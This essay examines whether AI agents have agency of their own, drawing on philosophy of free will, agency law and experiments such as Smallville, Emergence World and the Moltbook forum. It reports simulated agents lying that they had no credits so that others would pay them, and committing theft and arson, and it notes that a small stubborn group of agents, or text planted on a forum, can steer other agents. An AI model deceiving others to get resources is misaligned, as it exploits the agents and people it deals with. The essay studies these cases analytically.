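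Calling an act unprompted therefore describes only its trigger, not its structure. In the dictated version, the owner's message is the trigger and also supplies the content, so the structure contributes little beyond obedience. In the assigned version, she supplies only the trigger and the subject. In the in-character version, she supplies part of the structure but not the trigger. In the stray version, the timer and another agent's post trigger the reply, and her bicycle file explains almost nothing about it. Human influence on the reply is still pervasive, but it comes from people who were not thinking about this agent.

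Dretske used the distinction between triggering and structuring causes to show that what a person represents about the world can be a structuring cause of her behaviour, and so help explain it, even though biological events trigger it. For example, nerve signals trigger the owner's typing, but her belief that the thread is wrong helps explain why signals like those produce the sentence she types.

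How the structure came about matters more than what the trigger was. Somebody wired the thermostat for a purpose, and the thermostat's own past played no part in the wiring. Dretske argued elsewhere that learning can do the wiring in animals. A rat that has found food after a certain tone learns to press a lever when it hears the tone. The inner state that registers the tone controls the pressing because of what that state indicated in the past. He thought that this learning gives the animal reasons of its own, while wiring by an engineer does not.

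A language model falls somewhere between the rat and the thermostat. Learning shaped its inner states, but a company chose the examples and rewards. The forum agent's notes make it slightly more like the rat. Suppose the bicycle agent noted in March that its remarks about diaries drew long answers while its questions about brake cables drew none. If that note leads it to another thread about selves in April, part of the structuring cause is the agent's own history on the forum. The owner started that history, as parents start a child's.

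### Manipulation

The free will philosopher Derk Pereboom offers a version of the sceptic's argument that is harder to answer. He imagines Professor Plum, who weighs up his reasons and then kills someone for selfish ones. In the first case, neuroscientists steer Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life and then left him alone. In the third, a strict household and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything. Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not to blame in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him blameworthy. If so, he is not to blame in the fourth case either.

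Alfred Mele's version has a single manipulator, a goddess called Diana, who knows the laws and current state of a deterministic world. She assembles a zygote atom by atom because she has deduced that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up, deliberates like anyone else and does it. Many people feel that he is not responsible, yet he seems to differ from an ordinary person in a deterministic world only in that somebody planned him. Mele presents the argument without committing himself to its conclusion.

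Steering Plum from moment to moment resembles giving an AI agent a stream of direct prompts, and programming him at birth resembles training it. If Pereboom is right that the two undermine responsibility equally, a reply the agent makes unprompted is no more its own than one it was assigned. The owner's absence at the time would not affect whether the agent was responsible for what it did.

Mele has also argued more directly that a person's history matters. He describes two philosophers, Ann, who became hard-working through years of her own choices, and Beth, who was easygoing until brainwashers copied Ann's values into her overnight. The two now have the same values and powers of reflection, but Mele holds that Beth's new values are not autonomous, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to judge and control what she cares about. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply this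 account to robots, arguing that even a robot with all the capacities of a moral agent would lack the autonomy it needs for responsibility, because of how it came to have its values.

These arguments are about responsibility, which belongs to full agency, so they do not count against functional agency. Plum forms a plan, adapts it to circumstances and carries it out in every case, and Ernie would pass the experiment that Kenton and colleagues designed. Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right, the forum agent may still represent its situation and pursue goals, though it would not be to blame for an insult.

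The usual reply is that upbringing also shapes people. Parents give a child its language, its manners and often its religion without its consent and long before it can assess them. If values from outside ruled out responsibility, nobody would be responsible for anything. Pereboom accepts roughly this conclusion for the kind of responsibility that would make people deserve blame. Some of his opponents say that Plum is responsible despite being programmed, provided that he reflects and acts on his own reasons. On either view, outside influence affects the responsibility of AI agents and people in the same way, so the sceptic has no special objection to the forum agent.

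If their objection is to apply to AI agents but not to people, Hakli and Mäkelä need a relevant difference between training and upbringing. One possible difference is that a child gradually takes part in the process. She argues back, has friends whose parents believe other things, and may leave the religion at nineteen. Mele's account allows for this, since a small child has few powers of judgement for anyone to bypass, and what matters is whether she can use them once she has them. A company, by contrast, can adjust a model until its responses are acceptable, and the finished model cannot do anything comparable in return. This difference seems real, but it concerns what the system can now do about its values as much as where they came from. If an agent could revise its values for good reasons, it would be hard to exclude it on the ground that it began with somebody else's.

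Another difference favours the agent. Diana planned one particular act and the neuroscientists wanted a murder, but nobody planned the remark about diaries in the stray version. The company wanted a model that gave sensible answers, the forum's designers wanted traffic, and the owner wanted to know about brake cables. Such diffuse influence looks more like a culture's than a manipulator's. That comparison no longer holds if another user has planted a text on the forum to make agents respond as he wishes, as people did on Moltbook.

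Edits to the persona file come closest to the case of Beth. Suppose an agent has argued as a sceptic for two months, and its notes are full of sceptical arguments. One night its owner replaces "sceptical" with "devout" in the file and deletes the notes. The next morning the agent fluently defends the existence of souls. A second agent makes the same change to its own file after losing an argument about souls that ran through six threads and is recorded in its notes. Both agents now have the same persona file, and a reader of that morning's posts could not tell them apart, but an engineer could tell which was which from the logs. Anyone who thinks history matters has a reason to treat the two agents differently, although the second may only have been giving way to pressure.

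### Acting through another

One can also ask whether an AI agent's owner acts through it. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "proxy agency" for getting what one wants by having other people act on one's behalf, as patients do with surgeons and voters do with representatives. In the assigned version, the owner exercises proxy agency over the forum because she gets the comment she wants there without writing it. A surgeon who operates for somebody else's benefit is still an agent, so the owner's proxy agency doesn't cancel the agency of whatever acts for her. It doesn't establish that agency either, since an ordinary script would have posted the dictated sentence just as well.

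*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft, uses the term more narrowly, for a state in which people experience a personalised system's actions as a continuation of their own will. The draft describes an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. Its trades feel like hers, so she approves them all, including a strategy she never asked for that exploits less informed traders. Research on delegation usually attributes such lapses to distance between people and what their machines do. The draft proposes that closeness can have the same effect, because people who feel that an action is their own are slower to check it for wrongdoing. This prediction still needs to be tested experimentally.

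If it is correct, owners can't reliably tell what they did and what their agents did. The owner of the in-character agent may feel that she practically wrote the line about diaries, because it has the bluntness she asked for. If another owner's bicycle agent wrote the same line, she may be astonished and conclude that it has a mind of its own. In both cases the agent worked out the sentence without its owner, and her feeling of authorship depends mainly on whether she recognises the result.

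Feng and colleagues measure the owner's part by what she has to do while the agent works. They describe five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role, and illustrate them all with the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. The model and its tools are the same at every level.

| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
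|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests searches or summarises a passage when she wants it to. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work. The user can edit the agent's plan and take over a task at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. She can request changes but not take over. |
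| 4 | Approver | The agent comes to the user only when it cannot proceed without her, for example for a password or permission to do something consequential. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its activity log and has an emergency off-switch. |

In the dictated reply, the owner is clearly the operator. In the assigned reply, she may be only an observer once she has gone to lunch, the role that goes with the highest level of autonomy, even though she set the end goal and the subject. The scheme allows this because its levels measure executive autonomy, and even at level 5 the agent is carrying out the user's request. Nobody requested the in-character and stray replies, so the scheme can describe how little the owner did while the agent wrote them, but not where their goals came from. She is also more than an observer in the strict sense, since she can message the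 agent or edit its files whenever she likes.

Feng and colleagues regard an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. A developer could move the forum agent from level 5 to level 4 by making it ask permission before each post. The model would have the same dispositions, and if the owner approved every post without reading it, the forum would look the same. The level of autonomy is therefore poor evidence of whether an agent has goals of its own.

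They propose finding an agent's level by letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding human help step by step until it succeeds often enough. An independent body could then issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would hold only for a particular model, prompt, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. An OpenClaw agent that rewrote its own persona file would invalidate its certificate. An update to Moltbook's checklist could invalidate thousands of certificates at once.

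### When the law binds the owner

The bicycle agent could also do something that costs money. Suppose another agent on the forum offers a 1970s derailleur for $90, and the owner's agent accepts at four in the morning, while both the owner and the seller are asleep.

American statutes covered such cases long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly all states have adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. It calls such programs "electronic agents" and defines them by their ability to start an action or respond without a person's review. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

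A court could attribute a purchase to a person without deciding whether the program intended to buy anything. It would want to know whose program it was, what that person had set it up to do and perhaps what the seller could reasonably assume. The official commentary on the 1999 act treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. It also says that programs might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and leaves it to the courts to take account of this.

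The traditional law of agency is harder to apply. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American case law. Agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents to do so. In this legal sense, an agent is someone who acts on someone else's goals. But the agent also has to consent, and a court that applied the definition literally to the bicycle agent would have to decide whether software can consent to anything. Kolt uses the definition to raise practical questions, such as which methods a user has authorised when she tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, and whether the agent may pass some of the work to other agents.

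In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) advise against treating AI agents as human agents in law. They regard AI agents as fundamentally software and suspect that the human comparison helps people who want to claim that machines are conscious. They would use agency law to list possible harms, such as an agent exceeding its authority or serving someone else's interests, and prevent many of them through engineering. For example, a shop's software interface can refuse an order for a thousand pizzas regardless of what the customer's agent has generated.

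Companies have already had to stand by what their software told customers. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner who honoured prices that his AI tools had misquoted. They also cite the 2024 Air Canada case, in which a passenger relied on a chatbot's wrong information about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligence, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot's information was accurate.

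Neither the statutes nor the Air Canada decision makes an owner responsible for everything her agent posts. The contract rules would bind the bicycle owner to the contract for the derailleur, but they do not apply to a remark about diaries. If that remark had been libelous, a court would apply other rules on who published it and how careful the agent's owner had been.

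## Experiments with AI agents left to interact

On an open forum, an outsider can hardly tell how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its owner, because thousands of owners have written files that nobody else can read. Researchers who build a closed system know every word that people put into it, and they can change part of the set-up, run the agents again and compare the results.

### A goal planted in one agent

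Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built Smallville, the simulated town that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil assessed, and described it in *Generative Agents*. Its 25 characters all ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, and the findings about the town as a whole come from one run of two game days. Each character started with a written paragraph, and the software stored each phrase of it as one of the character's first memories. Maria's paragraph gave her a crush on a character called Klaus. The researchers also gave Isabella, who works in the café, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party there from five to seven.

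The researchers didn't tell anyone else about the party. Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them, spent the afternoon before it decorating, and asked Maria to help. Maria asked Klaus to come with her. Twelve characters heard about the party and five came. Of the other seven, three told the researchers they were busy, including a painter with a show to prepare. The other four said they were interested, but they had made no plan to go.

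An invitation could affect what a character did on the 14th only if the software retrieved it from memory at the right moment. The software gave each memory a score:

Score = recency + importance + relevance

The software scores each memory on recency, importance and relevance, rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds them, and puts the highest-scoring memories in the prompt. Recency starts at 1 and falls by half a per cent for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory, so after a day it is about 0.89. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when it stores the memory. Tidying a room got a 2 and asking someone on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. Retrieval sometimes went wrong, as when a character called Tom remembered that he was going to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but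 wasn't sure the party was happening.

The researchers gave Isabella's agent the end goal of holding the party, along with its time and place, and the agent worked out the guest list and decorations as sub-goals. The guests' attendance was further removed from the researchers' input, since other AI agents invited them. Klaus's attendance was the furthest removed, because the researchers had given Maria a crush on him but had not specified that the two would go together. Maria's agent decided to invite him, and Klaus's agent accepted.

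The design shows clearly where the idea of the party came from. Only Isabella had it at the start. For each character who claimed to know about the party, Park and colleagues searched its memory for the conversation in which it had heard. They found one every time, so the characters hadn't just guessed there would be a party. But the run can't show whether these agents would ever have held a party without being given the idea. Testing that would require running the town again without giving Isabella the idea, preferably many times.

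It is also unclear how freely the guests accepted their invitations. Park and colleagues noticed that the characters were too cooperative and suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests politely. Other characters suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to her party, and she rarely refused, although neither suited her character. Later she said she was very interested in literature. This looks a little like the new goals that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require of an agent, but it could equally result from the model's tendency to agree, with her earlier agreement stored in memory and later treated as part of her personality.

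The software around the model made a large difference to how believable the characters seemed. A hundred people ranked interview answers by believability. The complete system came first, ahead of human workers playing the same characters. The same model without access to the characters' memories, plans and reflections came last. In Coeckelbergh's terms, Park and colleagues increased the characters' virtual agency without changing the model.

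### Agents with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave the agents no goal. He ran six models three times each, one agent at a time, so no other AI agents could influence it. Each run lasted ten cycles. The agent could save notes, and its last output in one cycle became part of its input in the next. It could also write to a human operator, who replied briefly and didn't start conversations.

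The system prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." It also described the agent as designed for continuous exploration, required all activity to originate from the agent, and ended with "Enjoy!"

Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents gave themselves a project, some ran experiments on themselves, and some philosophised about their own nature.

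| Model | Project | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, o3 used what it knew about ant colonies to devise a route-finding method in which simulated ants also mark bad paths. It wrote a program to test the method but could not run it, and found four mistakes by checking it step by step. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by writing to the operator, but it began by reading its notes about itself. It then revised the experiment to predict only the type of action. An Opus agent compared its identity to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced.

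The pattern seems to depend on the model. If the same eighteen labels had been assigned to the runs at random, three or more models would each have shown a single pattern in all their runs only about one time in eighty. Szeider set the models to sample with little or no randomness, which would make repeated runs more alike. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Grok's randomness was set to zero and it still showed all three patterns.

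The instruction to do anything was less open than it sounds, because an agent that has to explore with only its notes and one human correspondent may turn to itself for lack of other material. The operator also influenced what the agents wrote. When the Opus agent asked about their exchange as a game, the operator remarked that it couldn't be infinite because he was mortal, and the agent made finitude its main discovery. But GPT-5 and o3 had the same prompt and tools and built things instead of focusing on themselves. Szeider used one prompt throughout, so his results show how behavior varies with the model but not how it would vary with the prompt's wording.

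After the tenth cycle, he also gave each agent's history to each of the six models and had the model rate "its own" experience from 1 (none) to 10. GPT-5 rated the GPT-5 agents' histories 1 on average, while Sonnet 4 rated them 7.3. An agent's report of its inner life can therefore change greatly when a different model takes over the same history.

#### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and let them write to each other for the model's system card, the report it published with the model in May 2025. The human input was a short opening such as "You have complete freedom" or "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." Anthropic analysed 200 of these conversations, each thirty turns long.

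The copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness. The word appeared in all 200 transcripts, on average 96 times. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages that stood for silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from different starting points, and said it hadn't intentionally trained for this. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the conversations recalls being startled that nearly all of them went the same way.

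Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift toward bliss in conversations between two copies of Claude to a game of Chinese whispers with AI-generated images, which usually drifts into caricature. The comparison suggests that a slight tendency can build up when each output becomes the next input, even if neither copy has bliss as a goal. If every message were 5% more effusive than the one before, after seven messages the tone would be 1.4 times as effusive as at the start, which a reader might not notice, but after thirty it would be more than four times as effusive.

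Anthropic also tried a version in which the copies could end the conversation. They usually did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the spiritual stage. This small change to the platform removed the most striking behaviour but did not change the topic. The result suggests that if the copies had a goal of reaching the spiritual stage, it was a weak one.

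The opening message can't be the only cause either. Anthropic's automated safety tests gave the models specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, and about 13% of interactions still reached the same state within fifty turns. In one, Claude began by planning a criminal network for a tester and ended with Zen phrases. Specific instructions made the pattern much less common, but when it did occur, it wasn't part of the instructions.

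*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of a later Anthropic system card, describes a repeat of the experiment with seven Claude models, using 200 conversations per model and several wordings of the opening. The most common topic varied between models, even though the same company made them all. It was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%), performativity (roughly, whether one is only putting on a show) for Opus 4.6, and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. The percentages combine the different wordings, so they don't show how much the wording mattered.

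### Goals for each agent but none for the group

Philosophical chat is hard to assess because it has no obvious way to fail. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave their agents a game with a score. In each round, the software paired two of 24 agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost the same number if they didn't. The researchers repeated the game with groups running on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

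The prompt contained the scoring rules, the agent's last five rounds and an instruction to think step by step. The model's task was to predict a player's next move, and the software counted the prediction as that agent's move. Nothing in the prompt indicated that there was a group or that anyone wanted the group to agree.

Every group settled on a single letter, and all except those running Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. In a version with only two letters, one model's agents kept a letter after a successful first round 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. Once a letter is slightly ahead, agents who use it match more often and keep it, while others fail more often and switch, so its lead grows until the group settles on it.

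Some letters won more often than others. The order of the list couldn't explain this, because the software shuffled it for every agent in every round. The individual model might have preferred certain letters, so Ashery and colleagues checked what agents picked in their first round, before they had any memories. They detected no preference in the two-letter games, yet one letter still regularly became the favourite.

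The bias came from how the model responded to particular histories. After two failed rounds in a certain order, agents in one of these games chose M 85% of the time. When M and Q were swapped throughout that history, agents chose Q only 45% of the time. Nobody had asked for this difference, which presumably came from training. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have revealed it.

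Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added a few agents that always used a different one. These agents changed little until their number passed a threshold, when the whole group switched to their letter. Popular letters took a larger minority to replace. A person who controlled the added agents could therefore decide what the others did without sending them any instructions.

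#### Five worlds

Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a report published in May 2026, describes a much richer set-up. Five simulated towns each had ten agents with the same ten roles, and each ran for fifteen days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Agents had more than 120 tools, which let them write blog posts, vote on laws, punch each other, steal and set buildings on fire. Emergence AI ran each set-up several times, found the overall pattern consistent, and published figures from one typical run of each.

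The agents were given goals, although the company says that the environment as a whole had none. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper from the same company, reproduces the prompts, which told every agent that its ultimate goal was to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". Every agent also had an energy level and a warning that it would die if the level reached zero. Agents needed credits to recharge, and they got these by impressing other agents or, illegally, by stealing.

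The prompts also mentioned much of the harmful behavior. Agents had to maintain their influence, and the suggested methods included punching or intimidating others to assert dominance, with a note that violence was a crime. The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The conflict mediator's role was to manufacture conflict, including through physical confrontations. These passages didn't instruct any agent to burn down the library, but they did suggest that the agents were in a story involving violence and destruction.

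The figures below combine the two accounts. Akkil and colleagues found deceptions by having a model flag suspicious actions, then checking each one against the record of credits, votes and actions.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
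| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 | 15 |

The count for the mixed world is rough, because Akkil and colleagues' breakdown of its crimes by agent comes to only 237.

With the same roles, rules and tools, outcomes varied widely with the model. The Grok agents were fighting within hours and were all dead in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke hardly any rules, but they neglected their own survival and had all died within a week. The Claude agents voted 332 times on 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour.

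Agents in the Claude world behaved worse than its crime figure suggests. In most of the confirmed deceptions, an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent some, although the record showed that it had credits left. The count of deceptions overstates how widespread the lying was, because one lie told to five agents counts as five. The table leaves out eleven other flagged actions in which Claude agents spread false claims as part of experiments they had declared in advance.

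Akkil and colleagues also compared how the same model behaved alongside different neighbours. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in the Grok-only world and 0.4% in the mixed world. The researchers suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained the Grok agents. However, the Grok-only figure covers all ten roles, while the mixed-world figure covers only three. On the first day in the Grok-only world, the intelligence specialist and the conflict mediator punched each other, and the resource strategist stole from the mediator. In the mixed world, the mediator and the strategist both ran on Gemini. A fairer comparison would include only the three roles that Grok played in both worlds.

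The comparison does match for Kade, the risk researcher. Running on Claude among other Claude agents, Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, making three violations in 4,122 actions. Emergence AI concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. Kade's numbers alone are too small to show this, since an agent with the higher violation rate would still break no rules in 1,826 actions about a quarter of the time. Stronger evidence is that none of the ten agents in the Claude world committed a crime. But all three of Kade's violations targeted the agent that had burned its home, which looks more like retaliation than a newly learned norm.

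An agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which Emergence AI describes as a milestone. Mira wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". A reader of the diary would probably ascribe a good deal of agency to Mira, but the entry is weaker evidence about the system, because the prompt had asked for diary entries and deep convictions, and parting lines like this are common in fiction. It would be more informative to know whether Mira had acted on the same conviction before anyone proposed its removal.

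These agents could die, but the designers had defined energy, decided that it would run down and told the agents to care about it. The agents may therefore not meet Barandiaran and Almendros's requirement that an agent have something to lose. A bacterium doesn't need to be told to stay alive, whereas the agents running on GPT-5-mini were told they would die and mostly did nothing about it.

### Patterns from training

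The main objection to finding agency in these experiments is that the agents reproduce patterns from their training. People have written many stories about Valentine's parties, small-town feuds and computers that wonder whether they are conscious. A model trained on those stories will continue them when a prompt describes a similar situation. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation of his results.

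Comparisons between models support part of this. When GPT-5 builds things and Opus philosophises under the same prompt, or when Grok agents fight and Claude agents legislate under the same laws, the difference must come from the models or their settings. The settings matter a little. Emergence AI used a version of Grok without step-by-step reasoning, and chose cheaper versions of all four models. The prompts also told each agent which model it ran on. If Grok's training text describes it as rebellious, seeing its name in the prompt might make it act that way. A careful repeat would leave the names out, or swap them to check whether the behaviour changed to match.

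Training is a structuring cause of all these agents' behavior, much as upbringing is for people. The objection counts against agency in particular only if the agents follow a familiar script regardless of what happens around them, which researchers can test.

Wilson and colleagues kept the model the same on Moltbook, changed the persona, and found large differences in how much the agents wrote. The mixed world allows a similar but less tidy comparison, because three of its agents ran on Gemini with different roles. Flora, whose job was to control the flow of resources, committed 114 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown by agent. The conflict mediator, whose role recommended physical confrontation, committed three. It was also much less active, but it still committed less than a tenth as many crimes per action as Flora. One would not have predicted this from the model or the plain meaning of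 the persona. What had happened to each agent in the town probably mattered, though with one agent per role, the difference could also be chance.

The naming game is the strongest evidence that agents do more than repeat familiar stories, because no familiar story has 24 strangers settle on the letter M. The agents' readiness to repeat what worked surely came from training, but which letter won depended on whom they met and what those partners had picked. The same agents would have gone along with another letter if a stubborn minority had used it. Researchers could also test this in a setting closer to ordinary life by changing the seed in Smallville. Instead of holding a Valentine's party, Isabella could invite everyone to bring a left shoe to the library on Thursday. If that invitation spread as well as the one to the party did, familiarity with Valentine's Day would not explain the spread.

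The conversations between two copies of Claude are weaker evidence of virtual agency. The copies reached much the same state from different openings, and sometimes from unrelated tasks, as one would expect if they were following a script. But they behaved differently when they could leave, which is some evidence of agency. An experimenter could also give one copy a reason to resist, such as a standing instruction to ask for evidence whenever the other says something about consciousness. If the conversation still ended in blissful silence, the pattern would have a stronger effect than the instruction.

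The standing instructions in Emergence World need to be tested in the same way. The company could rerun the towns without the line that lists punching and intimidation as ways to gain influence. If the Gemini town became peaceful, much of its earlier crime could be attributed to that one line by a designer. Continued violence would suggest that the model was more responsible and the designers less. Removing the roles and the ultimate goal as well would show how much the agents do with only a town and some tools.

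To test whether interaction matters, which none of these changes would do, a researcher could give one copy of the model all ten role descriptions and ask it to write the story of the fifteen days by itself. If Grok's story had everyone dead by the fourth day and Claude's had 32 new laws, interaction would have added little to what each model would write alone.

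## AI agents observed in use in 2026

In early 2026, AI agents wrote to one another on Moltbook, a forum that people could read but were not supposed to post on. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January after building it in a weekend by prompting an AI to write the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops*. Once an owner sent an agent a link, the agent registered itself and then returned every few hours on a schedule. The forum grew so quickly that The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone* raised its count from 35,000 agents to 150,000 and then to more than 1.1 million in successive updates.

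The researchers who collected these posts knew much less about the agents than the builders of Smallville or Emergence World knew about theirs. They could see what each account posted and when, but not its persona file, its owner's messages or the record of its runs.

### What the agents posted

Agents on the site often posted about being AI agents. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) traces the subject to the site's seventh post. In it, an agent called Dominus wondered whether it experienced anything when it researched a topic and updated its memory, or was only executing instructions. When another agent, DuckBot, said that a day of socialising had worn it out, Dominus replied that it had just had the same experience but didn't know whether it was genuine. Other posts were more practical. An agent called Sara sorted its possible actions into those it could safely take alone, those that needed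 care and those it should always escalate. When The Decoder looked, the most upvoted post was a warning that most agents install skills (add-on instruction files) without reading the source.

In the Moltbook posts that made the news, agents founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism, advertised cryptocurrencies and warned each other that humans were taking screenshots. A thread called "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge" included a complaint that humans had used AIs as slaves. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was also impressed at first but later called the site a "dumpster fire", as The Independent's *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook* reports.

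AI agents can start talking about consciousness without a human raising the subject. When Anthropic let two copies of Claude talk freely, the word "consciousness" came up in all 200 conversations. The subject also spreads easily. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, one agent's post about robot consciousness enters the input of every agent that reads it and leads to more posts like it. But a person could have written any of these posts.

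### People posting as agents

The simplest way for a person to get words onto the forum was to tell an agent what to post. A person could also write a post and submit it directly under an agent's name, without using a model, because researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* also describes a database that was open to anyone on the internet. It held the access keys of every registered agent, so a stranger could have posted as any of them. Even after a first repair, outsiders could still rewrite existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. Moltbook closed the last of these gaps early on 1 February.

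The same database showed that the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. Wiz concluded that the forum was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio discredits the forum's claimed size, since anyone could register thousands of agents with a simple program, but it is weaker evidence about who decided what the posts said. Most of the registered agents apparently never posted. Li's study of the forum's first two weeks found posts from 55,932 accounts and identified 18,651 owners, or roughly three accounts per owner. Also, someone who did run 88 agents would hardly have had time to prompt each one.

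Some of the traffic probably involved neither a person's attention nor an agent's judgement. Li found that four accounts had produced 131,399 comments, 32% of all those in the first analysis, and had posted nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four to one person running a script. If so, that person chose the targets and the purpose, and the accounts had essentially no agency.

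Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, told The Independent that the forum was probably a mixture of posts written by people, posts written by AI, and posts written by AI on a topic a human had suggested. These three kinds are close to the dictated, in-character and assigned versions of the reply about memory and selves.

Others thought that humans directed everything on the forum. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's judgement that the forum was "more puppetry than autonomy". It also relays a remark by Cobus Greyling, who works for a company that builds agents, that nothing there happened without explicit human direction. Greyling's remark is too strong, since Wilson and colleagues' agents, for example, ran there for a week on timers alone.

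The puppetry charge is fairer if it refers to indirect instruction. One of the rules files that Wilson and colleagues wrote stated that the agent had "FULL autonomy to act independently on Moltbook" and included instructions to start conversations and not wait for human input. An agent with this file takes the initiative because somebody told it to. *When Agents Talk* describes Moltbook's agents as "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". But the file doesn't specify any topics or opinions, so its instructions to speak leave the content almost entirely open.

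### What became of the forum

Moltbook was still busy after 6 February, contrary to Li's claim that month that it had largely wound down by then. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected posts until 9 March, recorded almost 149,000 new posts a day around 11 and 12 February, while comments fell below 10,000 a day.

On 10 March, Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook, the forum, for an undisclosed sum and that the forum's team would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reports that Moltbook by then claimed about 2.8 million agents and over 13 million comments, but that two independent studies found far fewer active agents. The site was still online in July 2026, when Lewis checked old posts against an archive and found them unchanged.

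Most of the early agents did not last that long. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, of the 53,809 accounts that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had stopped doing either before the last two days of the study. An agent may have removed the forum from its own checklist, or its owner may have switched it off, which seems far more likely. The difference matters a good deal for the question of agency, but nobody could tell from the forum which had happened.

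### Li's timing method

Li tried to separate prompted from unprompted posting without seeing anyone's instructions. An agent that follows its timer should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner sends prompts whenever she feels like it. Li measured the evenness with a standard statistic:

Coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their average. If one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours, the mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.63, so the coefficient is 0.16. If another agent leaves gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 10, 0.5 and 9 hours, the mean is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.5 and the coefficient is 1.13. Li treated a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous operation, one above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting, and anything between as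 ambiguous.

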